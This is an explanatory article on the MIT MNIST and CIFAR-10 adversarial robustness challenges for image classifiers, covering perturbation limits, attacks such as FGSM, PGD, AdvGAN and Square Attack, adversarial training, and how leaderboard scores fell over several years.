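# Standing public robustness challenges on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and unrestricted adversarial examples

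## What is a standing robustness challenge, and why did researchers start them?

A standing robustness challenge is an open invitation to attack a published machine-learning model, with a public leaderboard of attacks and no fixed closing date. The models here are image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "7" or "truck". Their makers trained them to return the right label even when someone deliberately alters the picture to get a wrong one. By opening a challenge, they let anyone test whether the training worked.

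The first two challenges came in mid-2017 from Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one for a model that reads handwritten digits and one for a model that recognises small photographs. A similar challenge later followed for TRADES, another method of training such models. In 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced a contest that let attackers submit arbitrary inputs instead of slightly altered ones.

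### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to fool a model but that would not fool a person. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, notes that the field has no agreed definition and prefers a wider one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Usually the attacker starts with an ordinary picture that the model labels correctly and changes its pixels slightly. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), the model labels a picture of a pig as an airliner after the attacker adds noise too faint to see.

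*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a very simple classifier to show why such a small change matters. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. An attacker who may change each pixel by a small amount ε raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. All these changes push the total the same way, so it moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, each pixel moves the total by only 0.001 on average, but together they move it by 0.784. Random noise of the same size moves the total far less, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel out.

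Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave enough like one near any given picture for the same method to work on them.

### The perturbation limit and the two datasets

An attacker with no restrictions could simply paint a different digit. Most research therefore sets a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon): the most by which the attacker may change any one pixel. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, then

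|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Mathematicians call this an L-infinity limit. It restricts how much any single pixel can change but not how many pixels change, so the attacker may alter all of them. Other limits restrict the number of altered pixels or the Euclidean distance between the two pictures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide written by both attackers and defenders, including Mądry. They concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They add that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

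The MIT challenges used two datasets that nearly every researcher in the field already knew. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. Attackers had to alter pictures from each dataset's test set of 10,000. The group's two pages, *MNIST Challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017), limit the change to each pixel to 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the MNIST scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is about 0.03, or about a tenth of the MNIST limit.

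The gap comes from differences between the images in the two datasets. An MNIST pixel is nearly always either ink or background, so even after each changes by 0.3, the two are still distinct (0.7 against 0.3) and a person can read the digit. Photographs depend on finer shades, and Carlini and colleagues observe that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Testing robustness to changes of 0.5 is meaningless on any dataset, because the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey.

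### How an attacker finds the changes

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights θ, to reduce a loss function L, which is large when the model assigns low probability to the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can instead use the gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises, while keeping the weights fixed. This is a white-box attack, which requires full access to the model's weights and code.

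The cheapest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes brighter or darker by the full ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper behind the two MIT challenges, that FGSM cut an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4%.

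One long step is crude, however. The gradient describes the loss at the original picture, and by the time the pixels have moved by ε it may point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and works out the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a pixel is 0.50 in the original picture and the limit is 0.3, it must stay between 0.20 and 0.80, so the projection returns it to 0.80 if a step takes it to 0.81. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. They started each run at a random point within the limit instead of at the original picture, because different starting points can lead to different results. Running the attack again from another random point and keeping any success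 is called a random restart.

An attacker who lacks the model's weights can still make a black-box attack, usually by training a similar model, attacking it, and sending the resulting images to the real target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but it tends to be weaker than a white-box attack. In the MIT group's own tests, the CIFAR-10 model kept 64.2% accuracy under the best transferred attack and 45.8% under the best white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense, because a model that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

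### Adversarial training

If attackers push the loss up, a defender can train the model on the pictures they would produce. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as a single problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any change δ within the limit can cause on a picture x with label y. The goal is to choose the weights θ that make the average (E) of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of training pictures against the current weights, adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures, and goes on to the next batch.

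Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the idea with FGSM, and cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trouble is that the result depends heavily on which attack stands in for the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on three kinds of picture:

| Trained on | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD |
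|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM pictures | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD pictures | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network had adapted only to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and PGD fooled it every time. A researcher who tested it only with FGSM would have reported a nearly complete defense. The third network lost eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and still misclassified more than half of the images under PGD, but it kept a good part of its accuracy under that attack, while the others kept almost none.

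A better attack might break the third network, as PGD broke the second. If a computer could find the inner maximum exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee robustness, but PGD finds a large loss that may not be the largest. To check how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture covered attacks nobody had written yet, and in the same paper they invited other researchers to try some.

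### Why every score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Defenders want to know a model's robust accuracy under the best possible attack, but this is usually infeasible to compute. Testing with any real attack gives either the correct figure or an overestimate.

Take ten images, all of which the model gets right when nobody has touched them, and two attacks:

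| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | 70% |
| Attack B | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | 80% |
| Either | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |

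An attacker can try both and needs only one success per image, so images 2, 5, 7 and 9 are lost and the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. The average accuracy under the two attacks, 75%, is not the model's accuracy against any attacker, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image. The 60% may fall if somebody finds a third attack that works on image 4, but image 2 stays lost even if later attacks fail on it.

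The MIT group's own MNIST figures show the same effect. The same adversarially trained model scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 90.4% when the attack used 20 starting points, and 89.3% when it took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Such attacks give only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. As of 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, such proofs mostly worked for networks designed to allow them, and often certified far less robustness than the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

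### Why the format appeared in 2017

How far a published score exceeds the true robustness therefore depends on how hard someone has tried to lower it, and for a new defense that person was normally its author. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods from seven recent papers that tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. None withstood a white-box attack.

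One detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten MNIST digits. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made against the undefended network. When they ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Another detector, for CIFAR-10, detected 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack that was not adapted to the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary pictures. Only one method, which added randomness to the network, was not judged completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them.

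Carlini and Wagner put much of this down to weak testing, which was also hard for outsiders to repeat. Seven of the ten methods came without source code, even after Carlini and Wagner wrote to the authors, so the two had to rebuild those methods before testing them. Carlini and colleagues mention a later study of defenses from 2018 whose authors spent five times as long on rebuilding as on the security evaluation.

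The MNIST challenge opened in June 2017, a month after Carlini and Wagner's paper appeared, and addressed both difficulties. Outsiders attacked the network, and they had its training code and design from the start and its weights after a first, black-box phase. The group wanted to clarify the state of the art on MNIST, and hoped that later work on defenses would adopt a similar format so that others could reproduce and compare results. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, an account of a later contest, compares the situation to cryptography: a model may look robust only because the attacks tried on it failed, often for trivial reasons such as gradient masking, where the model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker but the adversarial examples still exist.

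Researchers were also trying fixed-term contests. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one for the NIPS machine-learning conference that ran from July to 1 October 2017. The organisers tested 107 defenses against black-box attacks on secret images and ranked them by average score. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against its worst attack. A standing challenge instead keeps one model in place for years, so that attackers can study it and build on earlier entries, and the main result is the lowest score anyone has reached.

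## How did the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges work?

Mądry's group ran each challenge in two phases. The first was a black-box phase with a deadline, and the second was a white-box phase on the same network with no closing date. The black-box phase had to come first because, once the weights were public, nobody could be sure that an attacker hadn't used them.

In the August 2017 version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues argued that their results put secure neural networks within reach, and offered the challenges to support that claim further. They also expected outside attacks to measure the networks' robustness more accurately and perhaps produce new attack methods.

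### What the group published and what it kept secret

The group adversarially trained a network for each dataset, using the same perturbation limit that attackers had to follow. The MNIST network is small. It has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as strokes, and a fully connected layer that combines them. The CIFAR-10 network is much larger and designed for photographs.

The group published the training code, both network designs, and two trained networks for each dataset, one trained adversarially and one trained on unaltered images. Attackers could practise on networks similar to the target by downloading these or training new ones with the code. The group kept the target's weights secret, along with its random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. With the code and the seed, an attacker might have rebuilt a close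 copy of the target.

Because the weights were secret, the group could in principle have retrained a network after seeing a good attack, or released a different one at the end. To rule this out, it published a SHA-256 digest of each model file while the weights were still secret. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one weight gives an entirely different string. The digest of the MNIST file begins 14eea09c. Nobody knew how to recover the weights from a digest, or how to make a second file with the same digest. After the release, anyone could check the digest of the downloaded file, which the group's download script printed, against the published one.

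A matching digest proves only that the released file is the one the group had committed to. To check that the group had also used that file to score the entries, entrants could run the released network on the images they had submitted. The group had sent each entrant the secret network's prediction for every image, so they could see whether the released network gave the same answers.

### How to submit an attack

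An entry was a single file with an altered version of each of the 10,000 test images. For MNIST this meant 10,000 rows of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each number had to stay within 0.3 of the original and between 0 and 1, so an attacker could brighten a black background pixel to 0.3 but not darken it.

The entrant emailed the file to the group, which ran a script to check that the images stayed within the limit and to count how many the secret network still labelled correctly. The group replied with the overall accuracy and the prediction for each image. Entrants had the same script and could try a file on a public network before sending it.

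Each image counted for 0.01 percentage points of the score. In their own tests, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks classified unaltered images with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.3% on CIFAR-10, so an attack that left every image unchanged would have received about those scores.

Each file held one version of each image, so an entry gave the attacker one try per image. An entrant who sent two files could have used the replies to find the images that fooled the network in either file, then combined them in a third. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) point out that the rules set no maximum number of queries, but the submitted attacks did not query the secret network. These attacks relied on transfer from other networks.

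### The timetable

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Group's first entries | 28 June 2017 | 12 July 2017 |
| Extended black-box deadline | 15 October 2017 | 15 October 2017 |
| Release of the weights | 19 October 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
| Start of the white-box board | 6 November 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
| End of submissions | 3 May 2022 | no date announced as of 2018 |

Mądry and colleagues had planned about two months for each black-box phase. On 14 September 2017 they extended the MNIST phase because interest had recently grown, and the attack that ranked first arrived eleven days later. They moved the end of the CIFAR-10 phase from 15 September to 15 October at entrants' request, then kept the network secret for another eight weeks.

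White-box entries used the same file format as before. The MNIST board accepted them for about four and a half years. A 2018 copy of the CIFAR-10 challenge page gives no closing date, and Mądry and colleagues say there that they plan to continue for the foreseeable future.

### How the MNIST attacks transferred

The final black-box board for MNIST had eight entries, four of them from the group itself. A lower accuracy means a better attack.

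| Accuracy | Attack | Network it was made on | Entrant | Date (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.76% | AdvGAN | not stated | AdvGAN team | 25 September |
| 93.54% | PGD | three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July |
| 94.36% | FGSM, CW loss | "model B", a different design | Florian Tramèr | 29 June |
| 96.08% | FGSM, CW loss | public, ordinary training | the group | 28 June |
| 96.81% | PGD, cross-entropy | public, ordinary training | the group | 28 June |
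| 97.33% | Gaussian filter on selected pixels | public, adversarially trained | anonymous | 27 August |
| 97.66% | FGSM, cross-entropy | public, adversarially trained | the group | 28 June |
| 97.79% | PGD, cross-entropy | public, adversarially trained | the group | 28 June |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, compares the network's score for the correct label with its highest score for a wrong one.

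Among the group's own entries, attacks made on the ordinary network fooled the secret network more often than attacks made on the adversarially trained public network, even though the adversarially trained one was more similar to the secret network. Of the attacks made on the adversarially trained network, FGSM also did slightly better than PGD, although PGD is much stronger when the attacker has the target's weights. PGD fits its changes more closely to the network it is run on, and some of those changes may exploit quirks that the secret network does not share. The differences are small, though, with only 171 misclassified images separating the group's best and worst entries.

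Tramèr, who was first author on *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a 2017 paper about defending against transferred attacks, took the lead within a day. Tramèr's first entry used FGSM on model B, a network from that paper with three convolutional layers. For the second, six days later, Tramèr ran PGD against three independently trained copies of the secret network. This caused 646 errors, compared with 221 for PGD on the single public copy. A change that fools all three copies is less likely to depend on an accident of one copy's training and more likely to exploit something that all networks trained this way have in common.

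Tramèr may also have used more steps or restarts than the group had, but the extra computation probably explains only a small part of the gain. When Mądry and colleagues transferred PGD from a single copy, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.7%.

The winning attack, AdvGAN, works differently. PGD searches for a new change for each picture, whereas Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a second network, the generator, to produce the changes directly. Given a picture x, the generator G outputs a change G(x), and the altered picture is x + G(x). They trained the generator to minimise

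L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is low when the altered picture fools the network under attack. L_GAN comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered pictures from real ones, so the generator must make its pictures look real. L_hinge penalises changes above a chosen size, and α and β set the weights of L_GAN and L_hinge. On one undefended MNIST network, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three terms and 91.1% without the discriminator.

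L_adv requires a network whose gradients the attacker can compute. If the target's weights are hidden, Xiao and colleagues train a local model to imitate its outputs. When they trained this model once, on ordinary digits, the attack fooled three undefended MNIST networks 30.7% to 87.3% of the time. The success rate rose to between 90.1% and 94.0% when they repeatedly ran the generator's latest images through the target and retrained the local model on the outputs.

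The challenge offered no such steady access to the target, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they produced their entry. They may have used the adversarially trained public network, on which AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%. If they submitted the same images, the attack was nearly four percentage points less effective on the target, but it still caused 78 more errors than Tramèr's best entry.

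The group scored each file separately and the leaderboard shows only totals, so outsiders cannot tell how many digits the model classified correctly in every entry.

### The CIFAR-10 results and what a query attack added

The CIFAR-10 black-box board lists four attacks, all by the group and dated 12 July 2017. This should be the final board, because it comes from a 2018 copy of the page made after the black-box phase had ended. The two leading entries had not changed when Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly copied the top of the board in February 2019.

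The strongest of the four attacks, PGD with cross-entropy on the adversarially trained public network, reduced accuracy to 63.39%. With the CW loss on the same network, PGD reduced it to 64.38% and FGSM to 67.25%. FGSM on the ordinary public network left accuracy at 85.23%, about two points below the figure for unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, attacks therefore worked far better when built on the adversarially trained network, a close relative of the target. PGD also beat FGSM, the reverse of the MNIST result. The MNIST perturbation limit is about ten times as large, which may be why even crude changes transferred there.

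Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly later attacked both networks without using transfer. The weights were public by then, but their method, SignHunter, used only the loss that the network returned for each version of an image it tried. SignHunter starts with a guess about whether to brighten or darken each pixel. It reverses the guess for all the pixels, then for each half of them, then for each quarter and so on, and undoes any reversal that lowers the loss. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly allowed 5,000 queries per image.

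SignHunter reduced accuracy on MNIST to 91.47%, slightly lower than AdvGAN did. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.16%, which is 16 points below the best transferred attack and close to the 45.8% that white-box PGD had left in the group's own tests. The 63.39% on the leaderboard therefore measures how well attacks transferred from similar networks, and an attacker who could query the CIFAR-10 network freely would have lowered accuracy much further. No entrant could have run SignHunter during the challenge, because it would have taken up to 5,000 emailed files and the group's replies were to contain predictions, not losses.

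SignHunter was much less effective against the secret MNIST network than against the group's ordinary one. It fooled the ordinary network on all 1,000 test images tried, after an average of 12 queries. Against the secret network, it failed on most images and needed an average of 233 queries when it succeeded.

### Which attacks reached the board

The group promised to list a valid attack at the top of the leaderboard if it beat every attack already there. The group might also list a new type of attack that did not come first. It encouraged entrants to disclose their methods but did not require them to.

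The MNIST leaderboard fits these rules. AdvGAN and both of Tramèr's entries each set a record when they arrived. Four earlier entries had done better than the anonymous Gaussian-filter attack, so the group presumably listed it for its novelty.

The ICLR 2018 version of Mądry and colleagues' paper reports about fifteen submissions to the MNIST challenge, the best of which left the model with roughly 93% accuracy. The leaderboard lists only four entries from outsiders. If the fifteen include those four, about eleven submissions are missing, along with their methods and scores, even though a defender would want to cite failed attacks as evidence of robustness. In October 2017, an attack that left 93% accuracy would have beaten all but one of the entries, and the group would still have had no obligation to list it.

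The paper doesn't give the number of CIFAR-10 submissions. Mądry and colleagues write only that no submission went beyond the 64% of their own attack, which would be true even if they had received none. The requests for a later deadline suggest that at least a few people were working on attacks.

The group listed attacks more freely on the white-box leaderboards. Between August 2019 and February 2020, it added four attacks that did not beat the leader to the MNIST leaderboard.

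## How far did years of white-box attacks lower the scores?

Once they had the weights, attackers lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 92.52% to 88.00% in just under four years, with most of the drop on the first day. On CIFAR-10, the lowest published accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.00%. Nearly every record came with a new method, but a more careful and much longer run of ordinary PGD could have produced most of the gains.

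### The MNIST record

The group started the white-box leaderboard with six of its own attacks. The table includes three of these and all twelve entries from outsiders, as listed by Mądry and colleagues. The last column shows how many more of the 10,000 digits the network misclassified than under the attack in the row above.

| Accuracy | Attack | Submitted by | Date | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
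| 96.36% | FGSM | the group | 6 November 2017 | |
| 92.52% | PGD, 100 steps | the group | 6 November 2017 | 384 |
| 89.62% | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | the group | 6 November 2017 | 290 |
| 88.85% | Logit difference, chosen target label | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 77 |
| 88.79% | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 August 2018 | 6 |
| 88.59% | Interval attacks | Shiqi Wang | 6 January 2019 | 20 |
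| 88.56% | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | Tianhang Zheng | 13 January 2019 | 3 |
| 88.42% | Interval attacks | Shiqi Wang | 28 February 2019 | 14 |
| 88.36% | MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 August 2019 | 6 |
| 88.32% | First-order adversary with quantized gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 October 2019 | 4 |
| 88.25% | Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 January 2020 | 7 |
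| 88.13% | PGD with output-diversified initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 February 2020 | 12 |
| 88.06% | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | probably February 2020 | 7 |
| 88.04% | PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 October 2020 | 2 |
| 88.00% | Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 August 2021 | 4 |

The board dates Zheng's last entry to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. The year was probably 2020, a leap year. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) still ranked their own 88.36% first in October 2019, which would have been wrong if Zheng's 88.06% had already been on the board. With the date corrected, all twelve outside entries were records when they arrived, including four from August 2019 to mid-February 2020 that would not have been records under the printed date.

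One run of PGD made the model misread 748 digits. Running it 50 times and counting every digit misread in at least one run raised the total by 290, to 1,038. Outsiders' later attacks added another 162. Gupta's entry accounts for 77 of those, and the other eleven entries together added 85 in more than three years.

Restarts helped so much because, on many digits, PGD finds a mistake from only some starting points. If one run in 20 succeeds on a digit, a single run fails 95% of the time, but the chance that 50 independent runs all fail is only 8%. If one run in 10,000 succeeds, that chance is 99.5%. After the first day, most of the remaining digits that anyone could break were presumably ones on which very few runs succeed.

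### Aiming at one wrong label

A network gives each label a score, its logit, and picks the label with the highest. Write z_y for the logit of the correct label. The group's own PGD entries raised one of two losses:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

CW loss = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The wrong label in the CW loss can change from one step to the next. Gupta instead picked one wrong label t for each digit and raised z_t − z_y. The entry's title calls the label "optimally chosen" but doesn't explain how Gupta chose it. MultiTargeted, from Gowal's team at DeepMind, avoids this choice by running PGD separately against each of the nine wrong labels and keeping any image that fools the model.

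Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a picture of a single pixel and a classifier with three labels. To put numbers on it, let u be the change to the pixel, anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the two wrong labels trail the correct one as follows:

z₁ − z₀ = u − 1.2

z₂ − z₀ = −1.5u − 1.2

Label 1 can never beat the correct label, because it is still 0.2 behind at u = 1. Label 2 beats the correct label by 0.3 at u = −1. The CW loss uses the larger of the two differences, which is label 1's for any positive u. An attack that starts at a positive u therefore climbs to u = 1 and gets stuck, while one that starts at a negative u moves to u = −1 and succeeds. At least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, but one run targeting each wrong label always succeeds.

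The same holds for any network whose logits change linearly within the perturbation limit. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear too, with no local maximum below the global one, so one run per wrong label is certain to find the best attack. Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three labels and attacked each with ordinary PGD from two starting points. PGD missed 3.8% of the inputs that an attacker could have broken, and 7.6% of those where only one wrong label could win. A robust network tends to leave few wrong labels within reach, so the problem should be worst for robust networks.

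Deep networks are not linear, but some are closer to linear than others. Gowal and colleagues compared gradients at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. The CIFAR-10 network's gradients mostly pointed in the same few directions, as they would in a linear model, but the MNIST network's did not. Consistent with this, MultiTargeted was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD against the MNIST network. At 1.8 million gradient steps per digit, MultiTargeted left the network with 88.43% accuracy and PGD left it with 88.21%. The 88.36% on the leaderboard comes from a mixture that adds the CW loss as a tenth target.

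On this network, aiming at single labels did no better than ordinary PGD with the same computation, so the loss alone probably does not explain Gupta's 77 extra errors. Gupta may also have used more steps or restarts, which the board does not list.

### Moving many pictures together

PGD works on each picture by itself. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, moved a batch of M pictures at once and let each picture's step depend on the others. Picture i moves in the direction

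sign( ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ] )

where the last gradient is taken with respect to xⱼ. After each step, the attack projects the picture back within the limit, as PGD does. K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h) measures similarity. It is close to 1 for two pictures that look alike and close to 0 for two that don't, with h setting how quickly it falls. The first term in the sum borrows the gradients of similar pictures, and the second pushes the pictures apart. The constant c sets how much the neighbours count, and with c = 0 or a batch of one the method is simply PGD.

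The formula is meant to shift the whole distribution of test pictures towards high loss and away from where it started, instead of solving a separate problem for each of the 10,000 pictures. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 200 and c = 1.1 for their best MNIST result. They found that their changes concentrated around the digit's strokes, while PGD scattered changes over the picture.

A single run of the new method left about 90.5% accuracy on MNIST, while a single run of PGD left about 92.5%, a difference of about 200 digits. When both attacks had 50 restarts of 200 steps, the new method left 88.79% and PGD left 89.49%. The restarts cut the difference by about two-thirds, to 70 digits. PGD with momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction, left 89.29%.

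On CIFAR-10 the advantage nearly vanished. A single run without a random start reduced accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD, a difference of 11 photographs. Zheng and colleagues suspect that photographs vary too much for the test set to represent their distribution.

### Choosing better starting points

Two groups kept PGD as the last stage of the attack and worked on its starting point. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used bound propagation, a tool from research on proving robustness. Bound propagation computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any image in a given region. A check based on these limits never misses an adversarial example, but the limits may be so loose that the check flags regions containing none.

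Wang and colleagues used a version in which the limits are two parallel lines, and they call the slope of those lines the interval gradient. For example, if an input x lies between 0 and 1 and the output must lie between 2x and 2x + 3, the interval gradient is 2. It describes the trend across the region, unlike an ordinary gradient, which describes a single point and can be distorted by a small bump there.

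The attack starts with a small region around the current picture and enlarges it until the limits no longer rule out a mistake, or until the region reaches half the maximum allowed perturbation. Then it moves the picture along the interval gradient and repeats. If it finds no mistake after a set number of rounds, it runs PGD from the current picture. A very small region gives little more than the ordinary gradient, while a very large one makes the limits too loose to give a useful direction.

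The interval attack bears on Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Wang and colleagues repeated the test behind that conjecture on two digits, with 100,000 starting points. PGD failed from every start, and its losses clustered as before. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the same starts, so clustered losses are poor evidence that no higher loss exists.

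Wang and colleagues picked the two digits from those that the interval attack could break and PGD could not, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Their paper reports a success rate on the challenge network of 11.6% for the interval attack and 7.2% for PGD, a relative gain of 61%. But the group's own PGD entry, with 50 restarts, had already reached 10.4%. The interval attack's best result broke 120 more digits than that entry, a gain of about 12%.

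The second method is output-diversified initialization, from Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, a paper of 2020. An ordinary restart adds random noise to the pixels, which may hardly affect what the network outputs, so 50 random starts can amount to nearly the same start 50 times. Tashiro and colleagues choose a random direction in the outputs instead. They draw a list w of random numbers between −1 and 1, one for each label, and take two steps of

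x ← Π[x + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(x)))]

Here f(x) is the list of logits and η is the step size. One draw might push up the scores for "3" and "8" and push down the score for "5", while the next might change the scores differently. PGD then starts from the resulting point. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the logits at two starting points were on average 6.41 apart with this method and 0.38 apart with ordinary random starts.

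Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start with 20 restarts and equal computation. On MNIST, the new starts lowered accuracy from 90.31% to 90.21%, a difference of only ten digits. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it from 46.06% to 44.45%, or 161 photographs. The CIFAR-10 baseline was weak, however, because Zheng had already reached 45.21% with half as many restarts of ordinary PGD. The gain over Zheng's result is 76 photographs. With more steps and restarts, the new method lowered MNIST accuracy to 88.13% and led the MNIST leaderboard for about two weeks.

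### Searching without gradients

All these methods use gradients in some form and can fail where gradients are misleading. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It queries the network and needs only the scores returned for each picture.

Square Attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker than the original by ε. It then picks a square at a random position and makes everything inside it ε brighter or ε darker than the original, choosing separately for each colour channel. The attack keeps the change if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square.

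The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover a tenth of an MNIST image, they are nine pixels wide. Over 10,000 tries, the area halves eight times, until each square is a single pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares partly because convolutional networks process small patches of the image, and they observed that these networks are especially sensitive when all the pixels in a patch change in the same direction.

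Croce's entry reduced accuracy on MNIST to 88.25% in January 2020, the lowest figure on the board at the time. Surprisingly, it beat every attack that used the network's weights without using them itself, most likely because this network's gradients are a poor guide to its weak spots. SignHunter, an earlier query attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, had reduced accuracy to 91.47%, so the choice of which changes to try evidently matters a good deal as well.

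### How far ordinary PGD could go

Gowal and colleagues also examined how much of this progress needed new ideas by searching for better settings for ordinary PGD. Their usual starting point replaces the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to the gradients seen so far. The step size starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold halfway through and again at three-quarters, so the attack makes large moves first and small corrections later.

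With the same 100 steps and 50 restarts as the group's entry, the tuned attack lowered MNIST accuracy to 89.03% instead of 89.62%, so the change in settings alone caused 59 more errors. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, it lowered accuracy to 88.21%, which would have ranked first on the leaderboard in 2019 and is 21 digits short of the final record. Ordinary PGD could therefore have produced 141 of the 162 errors that outsiders added after the first day, though not necessarily on the same digits.

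This run allowed up to 1.8 million gradient steps per digit, 360 times the maximum of 5,000 used in the group's entry. Much of the newer methods' advantage was that they reached the same result with less computation.

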